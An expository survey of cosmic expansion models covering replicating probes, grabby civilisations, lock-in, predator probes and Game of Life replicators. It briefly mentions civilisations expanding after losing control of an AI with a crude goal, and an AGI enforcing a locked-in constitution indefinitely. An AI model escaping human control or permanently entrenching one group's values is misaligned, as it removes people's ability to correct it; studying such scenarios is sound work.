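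A self-replicating probe with perfect instructions would still fail if its tools got steadily worse. Axel Kowald, who studies ageing at Newcastle University, uses this possibility in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) to explain why we have found no alien probes in the asteroid belt. He recounts that biologists realised in the 1960s that cells might face the same problem. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are themselves made partly of proteins, so a ribosome that makes mistakes may build worse ribosomes, which make more mistakes. Mathematical models from the 1970s gave two possible outcomes. If accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. If accuracy is above that level, as it normally is in living cells, the error rate becomes constant.

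Kowald admits that too little is known about self-copying machines for a realistic model, so he offers a toy one:

```
S(n) = qⁿ
T(n) = k / (S(n) − D)
```

S(n) is how well a probe of generation n works, where 1 is perfect, and q is the fraction of function that survives each copying. T(n), the time the probe needs to copy itself, grows as S(n) falls towards D, the level at which copying stops. The constant k sets the overall pace.

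Kowald supposes that each copy of a probe has 5 percent less function than its parent, that copying stops when function falls to 10 percent of the original, and that the first copying takes 500 years. Stars are 5 light years apart and the probes fly at 0.01c. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. They never get past 225 light years. Probes with no such decline would travel that far in 45,000 years.

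The result depends heavily on the 5 percent loss, which Kowald chose as an illustration. If the loss is 1 percent, the same equations allow about 1,150 light years. If it is 0.01 percent, they allow 115,000, enough to cross the Milky Way.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe good enough to escape this decline, but argues that nobody would want one. Judging by long-lived animals, he expects members of intelligent species to live for 100 to 200 years, or perhaps 1,000 if they abolish ageing and die only of accidents and disease. Even with perfect copying, his probes need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. The builders would care more about quick results nearby, so they would reject fewer parts and skip quality checks to save time. He concludes that the best design for them always falls below the threshold.

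This is a weak explanation for the absence of probes everywhere. Kowald sketches a relation between accuracy and copying time but has no data for it, and his conclusion has to hold for every civilisation that ever builds a probe, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. Builders that were themselves machines might accept a wait of 40,000 years.

His model also leaves out selection, since it treats all the probes of a generation as equally worn. If each probe built ten daughters and two were as good as their parent, those two could build the next generation, and the lineage would last even though most of its members failed.

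Shulman and Kowald disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different parts of the probe. Shulman's error correction protects the instructions, while in Kowald's model the machinery gets worse even if the instructions stay intact. Their remaining disagreement is over whether a probe can restore its tools to the standard in its blueprint before it builds the next generation. If it can, errors do not accumulate across generations. But if its measuring instruments deteriorate along with its tools, it has nothing reliable to check the tools against.

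Engineers have long known how to make tools more accurate than the ones they started with. If they scrape three rough metal plates until every pair fits together, all three must be flat, because three curved surfaces cannot all match each other. A probe could also measure lengths against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. Bacteria have kept their machinery working for more than three billion years, though on a warm, wet planet.

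Materials may be a harder problem than accuracy. Marinko, a metallurgist, ends his Centauri Dreams article by asking whether any material could survive more than 10,000 years in transit. He suggests investigating metals with no crystal structure, or designs that repair their own damage by heating. He also asks how much of itself a probe could make without ready-made parts, and whether carrying the equipment to do so would make it too heavy to launch.

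### Coordination instead of selection

Even if lineages vary and have plenty of time, a strong enough authority could stop the competition, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He questioned the belief that evolution tends towards more worthwhile forms of life. In one of his scenarios, people gradually hand over their mental functions to specialised programs because these do the work more cheaply, until an advanced economy runs with nobody conscious in it. In another, minds survive but lose everything that no longer helps them compete, such as humour, play and love.

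Bostrom concluded that under certain conditions the only remedy would be to control evolution by changing which kinds of beings prosper. A government might tax those who only want to multiply and subsidise those who live in ways we value. But whoever pays for such a policy falls behind those who don't, so it has to bind everyone. That requires what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, adds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It would solve some coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. A bad singleton would be equally able to suppress the competition that might otherwise have removed it.

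Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter, considers when it would be too late for such control. He thinks this depends on how well our descendants coordinate during one crucial era, which begins when competitive colonisation of the stars first becomes possible. As long as the home system is growing and inventing quickly, its people can send richer and better-equipped expeditions after anyone who leaves against their wishes. Once growth slows, the runaways have the same technology and a long lead. Threats from home lose their force, and even long-range weapons may miss, since a target can change course while they are in flight.

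At the other extreme, Hanson imagines a government that keeps all colonists' personalities nearly the same for a million years. Every colonist helps prevent neighbours, descendants and even their own future selves from deviating. If they all prefer to spread slowly, colonisation is slow.

Hanson claims only that the assumptions behind his forecast of an uncoordinated race have at least a 5 percent chance of fitting at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. Selection needs enough stable variety among the colonists and enough generations, but Hanson does not say how much of either. He gets many generations by assuming that no seed can reliably fly a million light years in one trip.

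His chapter also departs from his 1998 model, in which the frontier left most of the colonised volume nearly empty. In the chapter, a few colonists might give up the race and stay put, which harms the lineage so little that selection against it is weak. Their descendants would develop the oasis and then resettle the deserted ones nearby. Conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than it is worth, so the first to settle one can keep it indefinitely.

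A lineage's share of the settled region would then depend on how much of the frontier it held and how often it left settlers behind. Suppose one lineage holds 90 percent of the frontier and leaves settlers at one oasis in a thousand, while another holds 10 percent and leaves them at one in ten. The second ends up with about 92 percent of the settled oases. Hanson says such habits could be somewhat arbitrary, since the race hardly selects for or against them. Speed would decide which lineages held the frontier, but most of the settled volume would go to those that happened to leave settlers behind.

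### Fixing the aims at the start

A civilisation could avoid such accidents if it settled its aims before it spread. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make this technically feasible. According to the paper, AGI could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values and run institutions that competently pursued those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper calls a feature of the future locked in once events have greatly narrowed the range of ways it is at all likely to turn out, so a locked-in civilisation can still change within that range.

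Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a single power that dominated the world might preserve its constitution for ever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build every military and police robot to obey. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

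The scheme corrects errors in aims, as the majority vote corrects errors in bits. Distance need not weaken it, because each probe could carry a copy of the original.

Nothing in history has lasted nearly as long, but MacAskill replies that change could still end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. Values changed in the past partly because rulers died and could not choose what the next generation would believe. Digital minds need not die, and their makers could choose their preferences. New inventions have also upset old regimes, but eventually there may be little left to invent. Rival powers might still interfere, unless defending a star system is so much easier than attacking it that whoever claims it first keeps it.

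MacAskill also thinks that a short hold on power can grow into a long one. A regime that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and after seventeen of these doubling terms it would have lasted 1.3 million years. But if each term carries a 5 percent risk of losing power, the chance of surviving all seventeen is only 42 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves with each term, the chance of surviving any number of terms stays at about 90 percent. The regime therefore has to become safer with each term, even though each is twice as long as the last.

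Several steps in the argument could fail. The founders might fail to give an AGI the aims they intend, and that mistake would be preserved along with everything else. The original AGI might also misjudge situations that its makers never imagined, and approve a change they would have hated or block one they would have wanted.

The assumption that defenders have the advantage is doubtful too. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way past them. Even a united civilisation may have to face outsiders. He gives a roughly 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If these aliens met a civilisation that had refused to change, selection could begin between the two.

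Some people may not want lock-in. One reader of Shulman's blog called it bizarre to try to dictate values to beings billions of years from now, who will know better than we do what they want. MacAskill accepts that even a dictator might reflect and give up power. He isn't confident that lock-in will happen, but he expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humans.

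### Selected or merely first

A replicator can therefore come to dominate in two ways. Its features may make it spread faster or survive better than its rivals, or it may arrive before it has any rivals, take what it can reach, and copy itself accurately enough that none arise among its descendants. In both cases a single lineage could hold most of the reachable volume and resources, but we could infer what selection favours from its features only in the first case.

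It can be hard to tell selection from accident afterwards. Nearly all life on Earth uses the same genetic code to translate DNA into protein. In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that this might be a "frozen accident". On this view, an early ancestor happened to have the code, and any later change would have garbled too many proteins at once. Biologists have since found that the code is unusually good at limiting the harm from copying errors, which suggests that selection shaped it before it froze.

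If selection decides the outcome, we can forecast it without knowing who started, by working out which traits help a lineage win, as Hanson does for the frontier. If the founder decides it, we need to know who comes first and what they want, and small accidents may settle both. Replicators of some kind could fill the reachable universe in either case, but they would be aggressive only if the contest was long or the founder was aggressive.

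## Whether aggressive or durable replicators would spread furthest

Speed is only one of the habits that forecasters attribute to the replicators they expect to win. Philosophers who examined these forecasts separated four traits, which they write in capitals:

- FAST lineages always expand at close to the highest speed that technology allows.
- UNDYING lineages last for cosmic lengths of time, or at least until they meet other fast expanders.
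- LOUD lineages visibly change the regions they hold, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors.
- SUPPRESSIVE lineages prevent new civilisations from arising in their territory.

Selection favours being FAST wherever there are unclaimed stars, because the first to arrive can take them. It also favours being UNDYING, but mostly later, in the space behind the frontier. A colony at the frontier only has to last until it has launched its seeds, so lasting longer does little to help it spread outward.

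Suppose one lineage advances at 0.50c, but each of its colonies dies out after a million years and nobody replaces it. After a billion years the lineage has reached stars 500 million light years away, but its living colonies occupy only a shell 500,000 light years thick, which is 0.3 percent of the volume it has crossed. A second lineage advances at 0.10c and never dies out. It fills a ball with a radius of 100 million light years, or 0.8 percent of the same volume. The fast lineage has spread five times further, but the durable one holds nearly three times as much space. That ratio keeps growing, because the shell's volume grows with the square of time and the ball's with the cube. This assumes the fast lineage leaves enough behind for the durable one to live on.

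A lineage that uses a lot of energy is likely to be LOUD, because collectors that block a star's light also glow with waste heat. Being LOUD doesn't directly help the lineage, and fast expansion may not need that much energy. Probes might run on fission, fusion or antimatter and refuel from planets and their atmospheres. A lineage that stopped to enclose every star could fall behind one that didn't.

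Being SUPPRESSIVE could also be a side effect, if a lineage takes apart the planets where life might have evolved. Suppressing newcomers would help a lineage keep its territory only if they could otherwise take some of it, and a young civilisation surrounded by a far older one would struggle to do that.

### Bubbles that fill the universe

The physicist Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, compares the spread of life to a phase transition such as boiling, in which bubbles of a new state form at random and grow until they fill everything. Each bubble is the territory of one expanding civilisation. He assumes that self-copying probes can travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and that technology soon reaches its limits, so later civilisations have no better weapons or ships. Most civilisations might stay at home. The few that expand might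 do so to gain resources before distant galaxies recede out of reach, or because they lost control of an AI whose crude goal gave it no reason to stop.

If all expanders move at the same speed and use each region as soon as they reach it, the fraction of space that is still empty at time t is

```
g(t) = exp( − ∫ f(t′) · V(t′, t) dt′ )
```

Here f(t′) is the rate at which expanders arise per unit volume at an earlier time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that an expander that arose at t′ has reached by time t. The integral is the average number of expanders that would have reached a randomly chosen point if none had blocked another. About 37 percent of space is still empty when this number is 1, about 5 percent when it is 3, and less than 0.1 percent when it is 7.

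V grows with the cube of the speed, so a tenfold increase in speed offsets a thousandfold drop in how often expanders arise. Olson tests this with a universe where some expanders travel at 0.50c and others at 0.01c, and the slow kind arises 100,000 times as often. The two kinds end up with roughly equal shares, because the fast kind is 50 times as fast and 50 cubed is 125,000. If the slow kind arose only a thousand times as often, the fast kind would take nearly everything.

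Delays also matter. In another scenario, one strategy travels at 0.50c and puts each region to use within 10 million years, while its rival travels at 0.52c but takes 100 million years. A civilisation gets more by choosing the higher speed if it starts early, and the shorter delay if it starts late, when the universe is crowded.

Starting early helps far more than a slightly better strategy. In Olson's basic scenario, expanders move at 0.50c with a delay of 100 million years, and one arises every billion years in a cube of space about 4.6 billion light years on a side. He chose these numbers for convenience and doesn't claim they are likely. Under them, expanders would already fill about 88 percent of the universe. A civilisation that set out now would end up with roughly 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the large group of galaxies around our own, while a very early one would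 get hundreds of times more. Olson's later *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) finds that the first-mover advantage becomes overwhelming at speeds above about 0.75c, though it assumes that civilisations neither share resources nor fight over them.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reduces the problem to the rate at which galaxies start waves of expansion, the speed of the waves, and the earliest time they could begin, which it sets at 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If the waves travel at 0.1c, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever started one. For waves close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Making the waves ten times as common raises the filled share from 50 percent to 99.9 percent.

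Olson and Kipping both show that rare, fast expanders could fill the universe, but they assume in their models that a region stays full once it is filled. If colonies died out as in the earlier example, the same expanders would cross most of space but occupy very little of it.

### Grabby civilisations

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to work out how common such expanders are and when we might meet them. Their "grabby" civilisations have all four traits. They expand at one shared speed, change how their territory looks, leave no room in it for civilisations like ours, and never die out unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model has three parameters:

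- The power, n, sets how steeply the chance that a grabby civilisation has arisen grows with time.
- The timescale, k, sets how common they are. By time t after the Big Bang, the chance that one has arisen in a given small region is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another has already taken the region.
- The speed, s, is how fast they expand.

The power comes from a 1983 argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose life has to pass through several hard steps before it becomes intelligent, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step in a time T is roughly proportional to T, so the chance of completing n of them in order is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce intelligent life.

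Earth's history gives a rough idea of n, the number of hard steps. On planets where all the steps happen in time, they divide the habitable period into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If that remainder is a typical gap, there were about four hard steps. Life first appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and treating that gap as typical suggests twelve or thirteen steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value for n and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

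They estimate the timescale from today's date, because if humanity has some chance of becoming grabby soon, our date is roughly a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. This works even if we never expand. In their analogy, someone on a strange planet who can tell that she could jump 1.3 metres has learned something about its gravity, whether or not she jumps.

Hanson and colleagues conclude from the lack of visible alien civilisations that grabby civilisations, if they exist, probably expand at more than half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, light from a civilisation that starts a billion light years away reaches us after a billion years. If the civilisation expands at 0.50c, it arrives a billion years after its light, so we would have a long time in which to see it. At 0.90c, we would have only about 110 million years. Slow expanders should therefore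 be visible from most places that are still empty.

With these inputs, grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The time until we meet one depends on the power n and barely on expansion speed, because in the model civilisations that expand twice as fast also start twice as far apart on average. Half of all cases fall between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years in an example with n = 6, and between 0.2 and 0.9 billion in one with n = 12.

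### What our early date can tell us

Hanson and colleagues' main evidence for grabby civilisations is that humans seem to have appeared very early. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long. If planets around these stars can support life, the power law implies that nearly all civilisations should arise there in the distant future. They calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years.

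If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that finds itself in empty space has to arise before then. That would make our early date less surprising, although the future takeover wouldn't cause us to be early.

How much this should persuade anyone depends on what they believed beforehand:

```
odds after the evidence = odds before × P(early | grabby) / P(early | not grabby)
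```

Suppose half of all civilisations would appear as early as ours did if the universe is grabby, but only 1 percent would if it isn't. Our early appearance then multiplies the odds of a grabby universe by 50. Someone who initially thought a grabby universe was 50 percent likely would end up 98 percent sure of it, while someone who started at 0.1 percent would end up at about 5 percent.

Critics see the same fault in the starting odds as in the Doomsday argument, which tries to predict human extinction from how many people have lived so far. About 100 billion people have been born. If only 200 billion will ever be born, your chance of being among the first 200 billion is 1. If the total will be 200 trillion, your chance is one in a thousand. Finding yourself among the first 200 billion therefore seems to raise the odds of early extinction by a factor of 1,000.

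The philosopher Dennis Dieks objected in 2007 that this calculation needs a starting estimate from someone who has no idea where they are in human history. People's actual estimates of extinction risk already draw on knowledge of the present, such as which weapons exist, so anyone who then updates on their date counts the date twice.

The argument for grabby civilisations has to start from an equally strange state of knowledge, in which we know which stars will have habitable planets and for how long, but not that we orbit a Sun-like star 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. It is hard to know how likely grabby civilisations would seem from that position. The critics think the probability could be very small, because the scenario requires the power law and all four traits to hold. Five independent assumptions that are each 80 percent likely have only a 33 percent chance of all being true.

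The critics also use the argument against its proponents. Grabby civilisations would be enormous and very long-lived, so most of the observers who ever live would belong to one. If we are typical observers, we should expect to belong to one too. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* similarly finds that this kind of reasoning predicts with high confidence that we are part of a civilisation that spans our galaxy, and we plainly aren't.

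Hanson and colleagues can avoid this reversal because they compare only the birth dates of civilisations that arise in empty space, which leaves out everyone born later inside a grabby civilisation. That is reasonable if the question is when civilisations like ours begin. But whether the evidence favours grabby civilisations or counts against them depends on the comparison group, and nobody has settled which group is right.

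Kipping tries a rule that favours universes with more observers like us. If waves of expansion hardly ever start, civilisations are probably rare too, so there are few such observers. If waves start very often, such observers have little empty space left to live in. The rule most favours a universe about 63 percent full. Kipping also notes that Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps model in 2025. If complex life on Earth had to wait for enough oxygen, for example, rather than for a lucky accident, we could infer little about n from its late arrival.

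Our early date is therefore weak evidence that grabby civilisations exist. The claim that they would take over if they existed doesn't depend on that evidence. Kipping reaches a similar conclusion assuming a constant rate and no hard steps.

### Does aggression destroy itself?

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations would not live long enough to take over. They reasoned that every technological society eventually invents weapons that can destroy it, and that societies which settle disputes by violence don't survive long afterwards. Those that last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy have therefore learned to live with others and are the least likely to conquer it. In terms of the four traits, this argument implies that a lineage could be FAST or UNDYING but not both.

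In 2009 Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum similarly argued that a civilisation that keeps growing exponentially eventually uses up its resources and collapses, so the ones that last grow slowly or stop growing. Haqq-Misra and Baum proposed this as an explanation for why we see no sign of aliens.

These arguments identify real dangers, but they would have to apply almost without exception. Suppose every galaxy has produced just one civilisation capable of launching self-copying probes. By Kipping's figures, if only one in a million of these avoided destroying itself and chose to expand at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would now be full. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Other astronomers, cited by Kipping, use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that require every civilisation to behave alike.

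The same difficulty arises within a single civilisation. Sagan and Newman also suggested that civilisations would agree not to build self-copying probes because of the danger. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, replies that civilisations are rarely that united, and that once the technology is good enough, a few individuals could break the ban. Olson objects that Sagan and Newman had in mind a probe that copies itself for ever and consumes everything, including things its makers value, when builders could give their probes better instructions.

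If some aggressive civilisations survive, aggression works like another hard step. It makes expanders rarer and delays them, but the survivors still have an empty universe to expand into. The risk of self-destruction may also fall once a lineage occupies many stars, because no single war could reach them all. Aggression would therefore stop aggressive civilisations from spreading only if it destroyed nearly all of them before they left home.

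Sagan and Newman's argument is about violence towards others, whereas the models of expansion depend mainly on speed. Settling an empty star system doesn't require violence, so peaceful societies could expand as fast as violent ones, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do, but treat anyone they met quite differently. If Sagan and Newman are right about weapons, that is a reason to expect the winners to be FAST and UNDYING but not SUPPRESSIVE.

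The argument about resources also applies less well to a frontier than to a planet, because a population that grows only at its frontier no longer grows exponentially. After expanding at a steady speed for a million years, it adds only about 0.0003 percent to its volume each year. The lineage could keep spreading even if each colony ruined its own star system, provided the colony launched the next seeds first. But the lineage would then hold little behind its frontier, as in Hanson's 1998 model.

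### When settlement stalls

A lineage might also fail to fill space because its colonies lose interest in expanding. Geoffrey Landis, a NASA scientist, modelled this in 1998 with percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous material. He assumed that ships can cross only a limited distance, so each colony can reach only a few stars, and that colonies are too far apart for the home world to control them. Each colony has an independent probability P of becoming a coloniser, which settles every free star within its range. Otherwise, it never settles another star.

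The outcome depends on whether P is above a critical value. Suppose every star has six neighbours. A new colony was founded from one of them, so it has at most five left to settle. If no two colonies ever competed for the same star, each coloniser would found 5P further colonisers on average, and the expansion could continue indefinitely only if P were above 20 percent. When stars are arranged in a cubic grid, some attempts are wasted because different colonies reach the same star, and this raises the critical value to about 31 percent.

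Below the threshold, expansion always stops after a finite number of colonies, surrounded by settlements whose colonists don't want to go further. Far above it, colonists fill nearly everything and leave only small gaps. Close to it, there are both very large settled regions and very large empty ones. Landis suggested that Earth might lie in one of the empty regions, which would explain why nobody has come here.

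Durable replicators that stay put could therefore stop an aggressive lineage without fighting it, just by occupying the stars from which its next ships would have left. This result depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is the ships' range. If ships can also reach the diagonal neighbours in the grid, each star has 26 stars in range, and the critical value falls to about 10 percent. A variant with longer range could therefore cross gaps that stopped its relatives.

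The other assumption is that each colony's choice is independent of its parent's. If colonies that expand tend to found colonies that also expand, the habit becomes more common at the frontier, because colonies without it leave no descendants further out. An expansion that would have stalled on average may then continue through a few unusually persistent branches. Landis's gaps would also have to stay unsettled for billions of years, during which settlers might change their minds or die out and stars would drift into new positions. Kipping adds that the uneven distribution of habitable worlds, which creates the gaps in later models, would probably limit machines less than living settlers.

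### Probes that eat probes

Aggressive replicators could also attack their own kind. A probe needs refined metal and working parts, and the easiest source may be another probe. If copying errors produced a variant that no longer recognised its relatives, it might use them as raw material. Some have suggested that such predators could keep the number of probes low enough to explain why we have not noticed any.

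Forgan tests this with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations such as foxes and rabbits. Leaving out travel between stars, his equations for the number of prey, R, and predators, P, are

```
dR/dt = b · R · (1 − R/K) − d · R · P
dP/dt = e · R · P − m · P
```

The first term is the growth of the prey, which slows as they approach K, the most the star system can support. The second is the number that predators eat. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by e, and die at the rate m. Without the limit K, the two populations rise and fall in turn, because predators multiply when prey are plentiful and then starve after eating most of them. In Forgan's example, one cycle takes 8.6 million years. With the limit, the swings shrink until both populations are steady.

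He then places 500 stars in a ring of the Milky Way, between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from its centre, and connects them into a network along which both kinds of probe travel. In his standard run, each star can support 20,000 prey. Solving the equations for one star shows that predators reduce this by 95 percent, to about 1,000 prey with some 430 predators, so there are still probes at every star.

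Changing the conditions affects how the populations vary over time more than whether prey survive. When few probes leave each star, the network takes 200 to 400 million years to settle. When prey multiply faster at some stars than at others, the total populations keep rising and falling. Large numbers of prey usually survive, so Forgan concludes that predators would not prevent us from detecting the probes.

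Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think the comparison with foxes is misleading, because a fox starves without rabbits but a mutant probe that eats other probes can presumably still eat asteroids. They therefore let the predators grow on ambient resources as well. A shortage of prey then no longer starves the predators, so the balance disappears and the original probes die out.

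In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the predators would grow at a rate of 0.75 without prey, and the originals at 0.99 without predators. The predators still win, because once their population exceeds about two in the model's units, they eat the originals faster than the originals can replace themselves. Chen and colleagues also warn engineers against making a probe's ability to feed depend on its ability to recognise relatives, because a single mutation might then produce a predator that ate only the original probes, and the population would go back to cycling.

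However, their model does not include the probes' locations. On a real frontier, original probes that travelled faster than their predators could stay ahead and keep settling empty stars, while the predators took over the regions behind them. Either way, because the predators descend from the original probes, the same lineage would still dominate by volume and resources, although its members might have nothing left in common with what the builders wanted.

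### After lineages meet

Models of expansion cover little of what happens when two fully occupied regions meet. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether grabby civilisations fight or keep peaceful borders, because their estimates concern only the time before they meet. But the time after they meet is much longer, so what happens then could determine who holds most of the universe.

A lineage that tolerates others may end up in more places than one that insists on exclusive territory. Suppose two equally strong lineages each hold a volume V when they meet. If both share, each can settle throughout the combined volume, 2V. If they fight, each ends up with V on average, minus whatever the war destroys. A lineage that shares with those willing to share and defends itself against everyone else does at least as well as one that always attacks.

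That changes if attacking first is an advantage. Suppose that an attacker takes everything from a tolerant neighbour in three meetings out of four and loses everything in the fourth, and ignore the damage. It then gets 1.5V on average and its victim gets 0.5V, while two attackers who meet still average V each. If a fraction p of all lineages are tolerant, the averages are

```
tolerant lineage:   2V · p  +  0.5V · (1 − p)
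attacker:         1.5V · p  +  V · (1 − p)
```

Tolerant lineages do better only if p is more than one half. Coexistence can therefore sustain itself once it is common, but a few tolerant lineages among many attackers would lose most of what they had. If interstellar distances favour defenders, as Shulman argued, tolerant lineages can succeed even when they are a smaller share of the total. Each lineage also has a limited number of neighbours, so there may be few rounds of selection. The outcome could depend largely on whether the first lineages to meet happened to be tolerant or aggressive.

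Sharing also doubles only the volume in which each lineage is present. Their combined resources stay the same, so an equal split still gives each lineage the resources of a volume V. The two would gain resources only if they avoided spending resources on a war or used different ones, as a lineage that lives on starlight and another that mines asteroids might. Life on Earth has often worked this way. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. They have spread to nearly every place their hosts live without displacing those hosts.

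A lineage that hopes to share has reasons not to be LOUD. If it rebuilt every star system for its own use, it might leave nothing that a neighbour wanted. Visible engineering could also show others that it has resources worth taking, or make a peaceful lineage look like one that meant to take everything. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that evolutionary selection on a cosmic scale may tend to extinguish species that advertise themselves and their habitats.

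This would work against being LOUD but not necessarily against aggression. Whatever extinguishes conspicuous lineages would itself need to be widespread, durable and well hidden. It would also have to catch them early, because a lineage already spreading at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first sign of it. Selection for silence is therefore most plausible among slow expanders, whose neighbours have time to detect them before they arrive.

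## Whether self-replicators take over in cellular automata

Models of interstellar expansion start with lineages that already copy themselves. In a cellular automaton, one can instead set each cell at random, apply the rule repeatedly, and see whether replicators appear and come to occupy most of the space. The outcome depends on the rule, and in the Game of Life it may also depend on how many cells are on at the start.

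### What Conway expected

*Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays* (1982), by John Conway, Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy, contains Conway's proof that self-replicating patterns exist in his Game of Life. As Ghassaei explains in an online guide to Life machinery, the proof establishes that all the necessary parts exist but gives no exact plan for a replicator. Enthusiasts built working versions several decades later. Conway and his co-authors also thought that a large enough random field, given a very long time, would probably come to contain intelligent creatures that reproduce and settle parts of it.

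William Poundstone's *The Recursive Universe* (1985) reports that Conway expected living patterns to emerge, survive, spread and evolve in huge fields that start almost empty, with perhaps one cell in a billion on.

At that density, nearly every on cell is alone and dies at the first step. The smallest groups that last have three cells, either in a row (a blinker) or in an L-shape, which turns into a block. Each position allows six such arrangements (two blinkers and four L-shapes), so there is about one lasting object for every 1.7 × 10^26 cells, and neighbouring objects are typically 10^13 cells apart. A replicator would therefore have an enormous empty space to multiply in before it ran into anything.

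It is easy to accept that self-replicators would settle parts of an infinite random field, because every finite pattern, however unlikely, occurs somewhere in it by chance. That includes every possible replicator with enough empty space around it to make a few copies. It is much harder to say whether a replicator's descendants would go on to dominate the field by holding most of it.

### What happens in a dense field

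A random Life field with about half its cells on keeps changing for some thousands of steps and then settles into ash. About 2.9 percent of the cells are then on, mostly in blocks, blinkers and six-cell rings called beehives, with roughly one object per 12-by-12 patch. The final density is nearly the same for any starting density between about a fifth and two-thirds.

No one has found a replicator in such a field. Hintze and Bohm (2025), in *Rethinking Self-Replication*, note that nobody has shown Life to produce self-replicating entities spontaneously, so they consider it a poor testbed. Volunteers' computers have run trillions of random 16-by-16 patterns until they settled, also without finding a replicator. But those are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^77 possible patterns, and the replicators that people have built are far too large to fit in a 16-by-16 square. If the smallest replicator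 needed a million cells to be exactly right, the chance of finding it at any given place in a half-filled field would be about 1 in 10^301,030. The searches show that small replicators are rare or absent, but provide almost no evidence about large ones.

Rarity might not matter in the end. Suppose that a field starts with ε replicators per cell, and that each one's descendants advance w cells per step in every direction through whatever is in the way. The share of the field that they have not yet reached by time t is

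```
exp( − ε × (2wt)² )
```

This is Olson's calculation for expanding civilisations, with two dimensions instead of three and all the expanders starting at once. If there is one replicator per 10^100 cells and each advances one cell every hundred steps, replicators occupy half the field after about 4 × 10^51 steps. If they are rarer, they take longer to reach half but still do. But if ash stops them, w is zero and they never occupy more than a few isolated spots.

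So Conway's expectation could hold in the long run even though every dense field anyone has run has ended in ash. That depends on whether any pattern can keep advancing through ash, which nobody has settled. A sparse start removes most of the obstacles, but a growing colony will still eventually meet a block or a blinker.

### Why the size of the board matters

A finite board must end in a cycle. With N cells, it has 2^N possible states, so it must return to an earlier state after at most 2^N steps. The rule then repeats the same sequence of states forever. The cycle may have a single state, such as an empty board or one covered in blocks, or it may be very long. A 10-by-10 board has about 10^30 states. A computer running a trillion steps per second would need about 40 billion years to go through them all, though random boards of that size usually settle within a few hundred steps.

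On a finite board, replicators could in principle survive and dominate for ever in such a cycle, with births and deaths balancing out over each round. They could not keep evolving, because the cycle eventually returns every lineage to where it began.

None of this applies to an infinite board. A glider alone on such a board never returns to an earlier position, and a glider gun (a pattern that fires gliders at regular intervals) makes the number of on cells grow without limit. Life can also run any computer program, so a pattern could compute and store the digits of pi forever without repeating. An infinite random field contains guns and computers by chance, so it never settles completely, even if ash covers nearly all of it.

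### Gotts's sparse fields

Nicholas Mark Gotts published papers on the case Conway had in mind between 1998 and 2010. He worked on the first, *Emergent Structures in Sparse Fields of Conway's "Game of Life"*, with Paul Callahan. No computer can hold a field as large and empty as Conway's, so Gotts took small groups of on cells that must occur somewhere in it and ran them on an otherwise empty grid to see what grew.

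Blocks and blinkers are at first the most common objects in a sparse field, in a ratio of about two to one. Much rarer groups of ten cells can grow without limit, and Gotts and Callahan showed that no smaller group can. The growth comes from a pattern called a switch engine, which moves diagonally at one cell every twelve steps. A switch engine destroys itself if left alone, but it keeps going if it has the right debris beside it, and leaves a trail of blocks or gliders.

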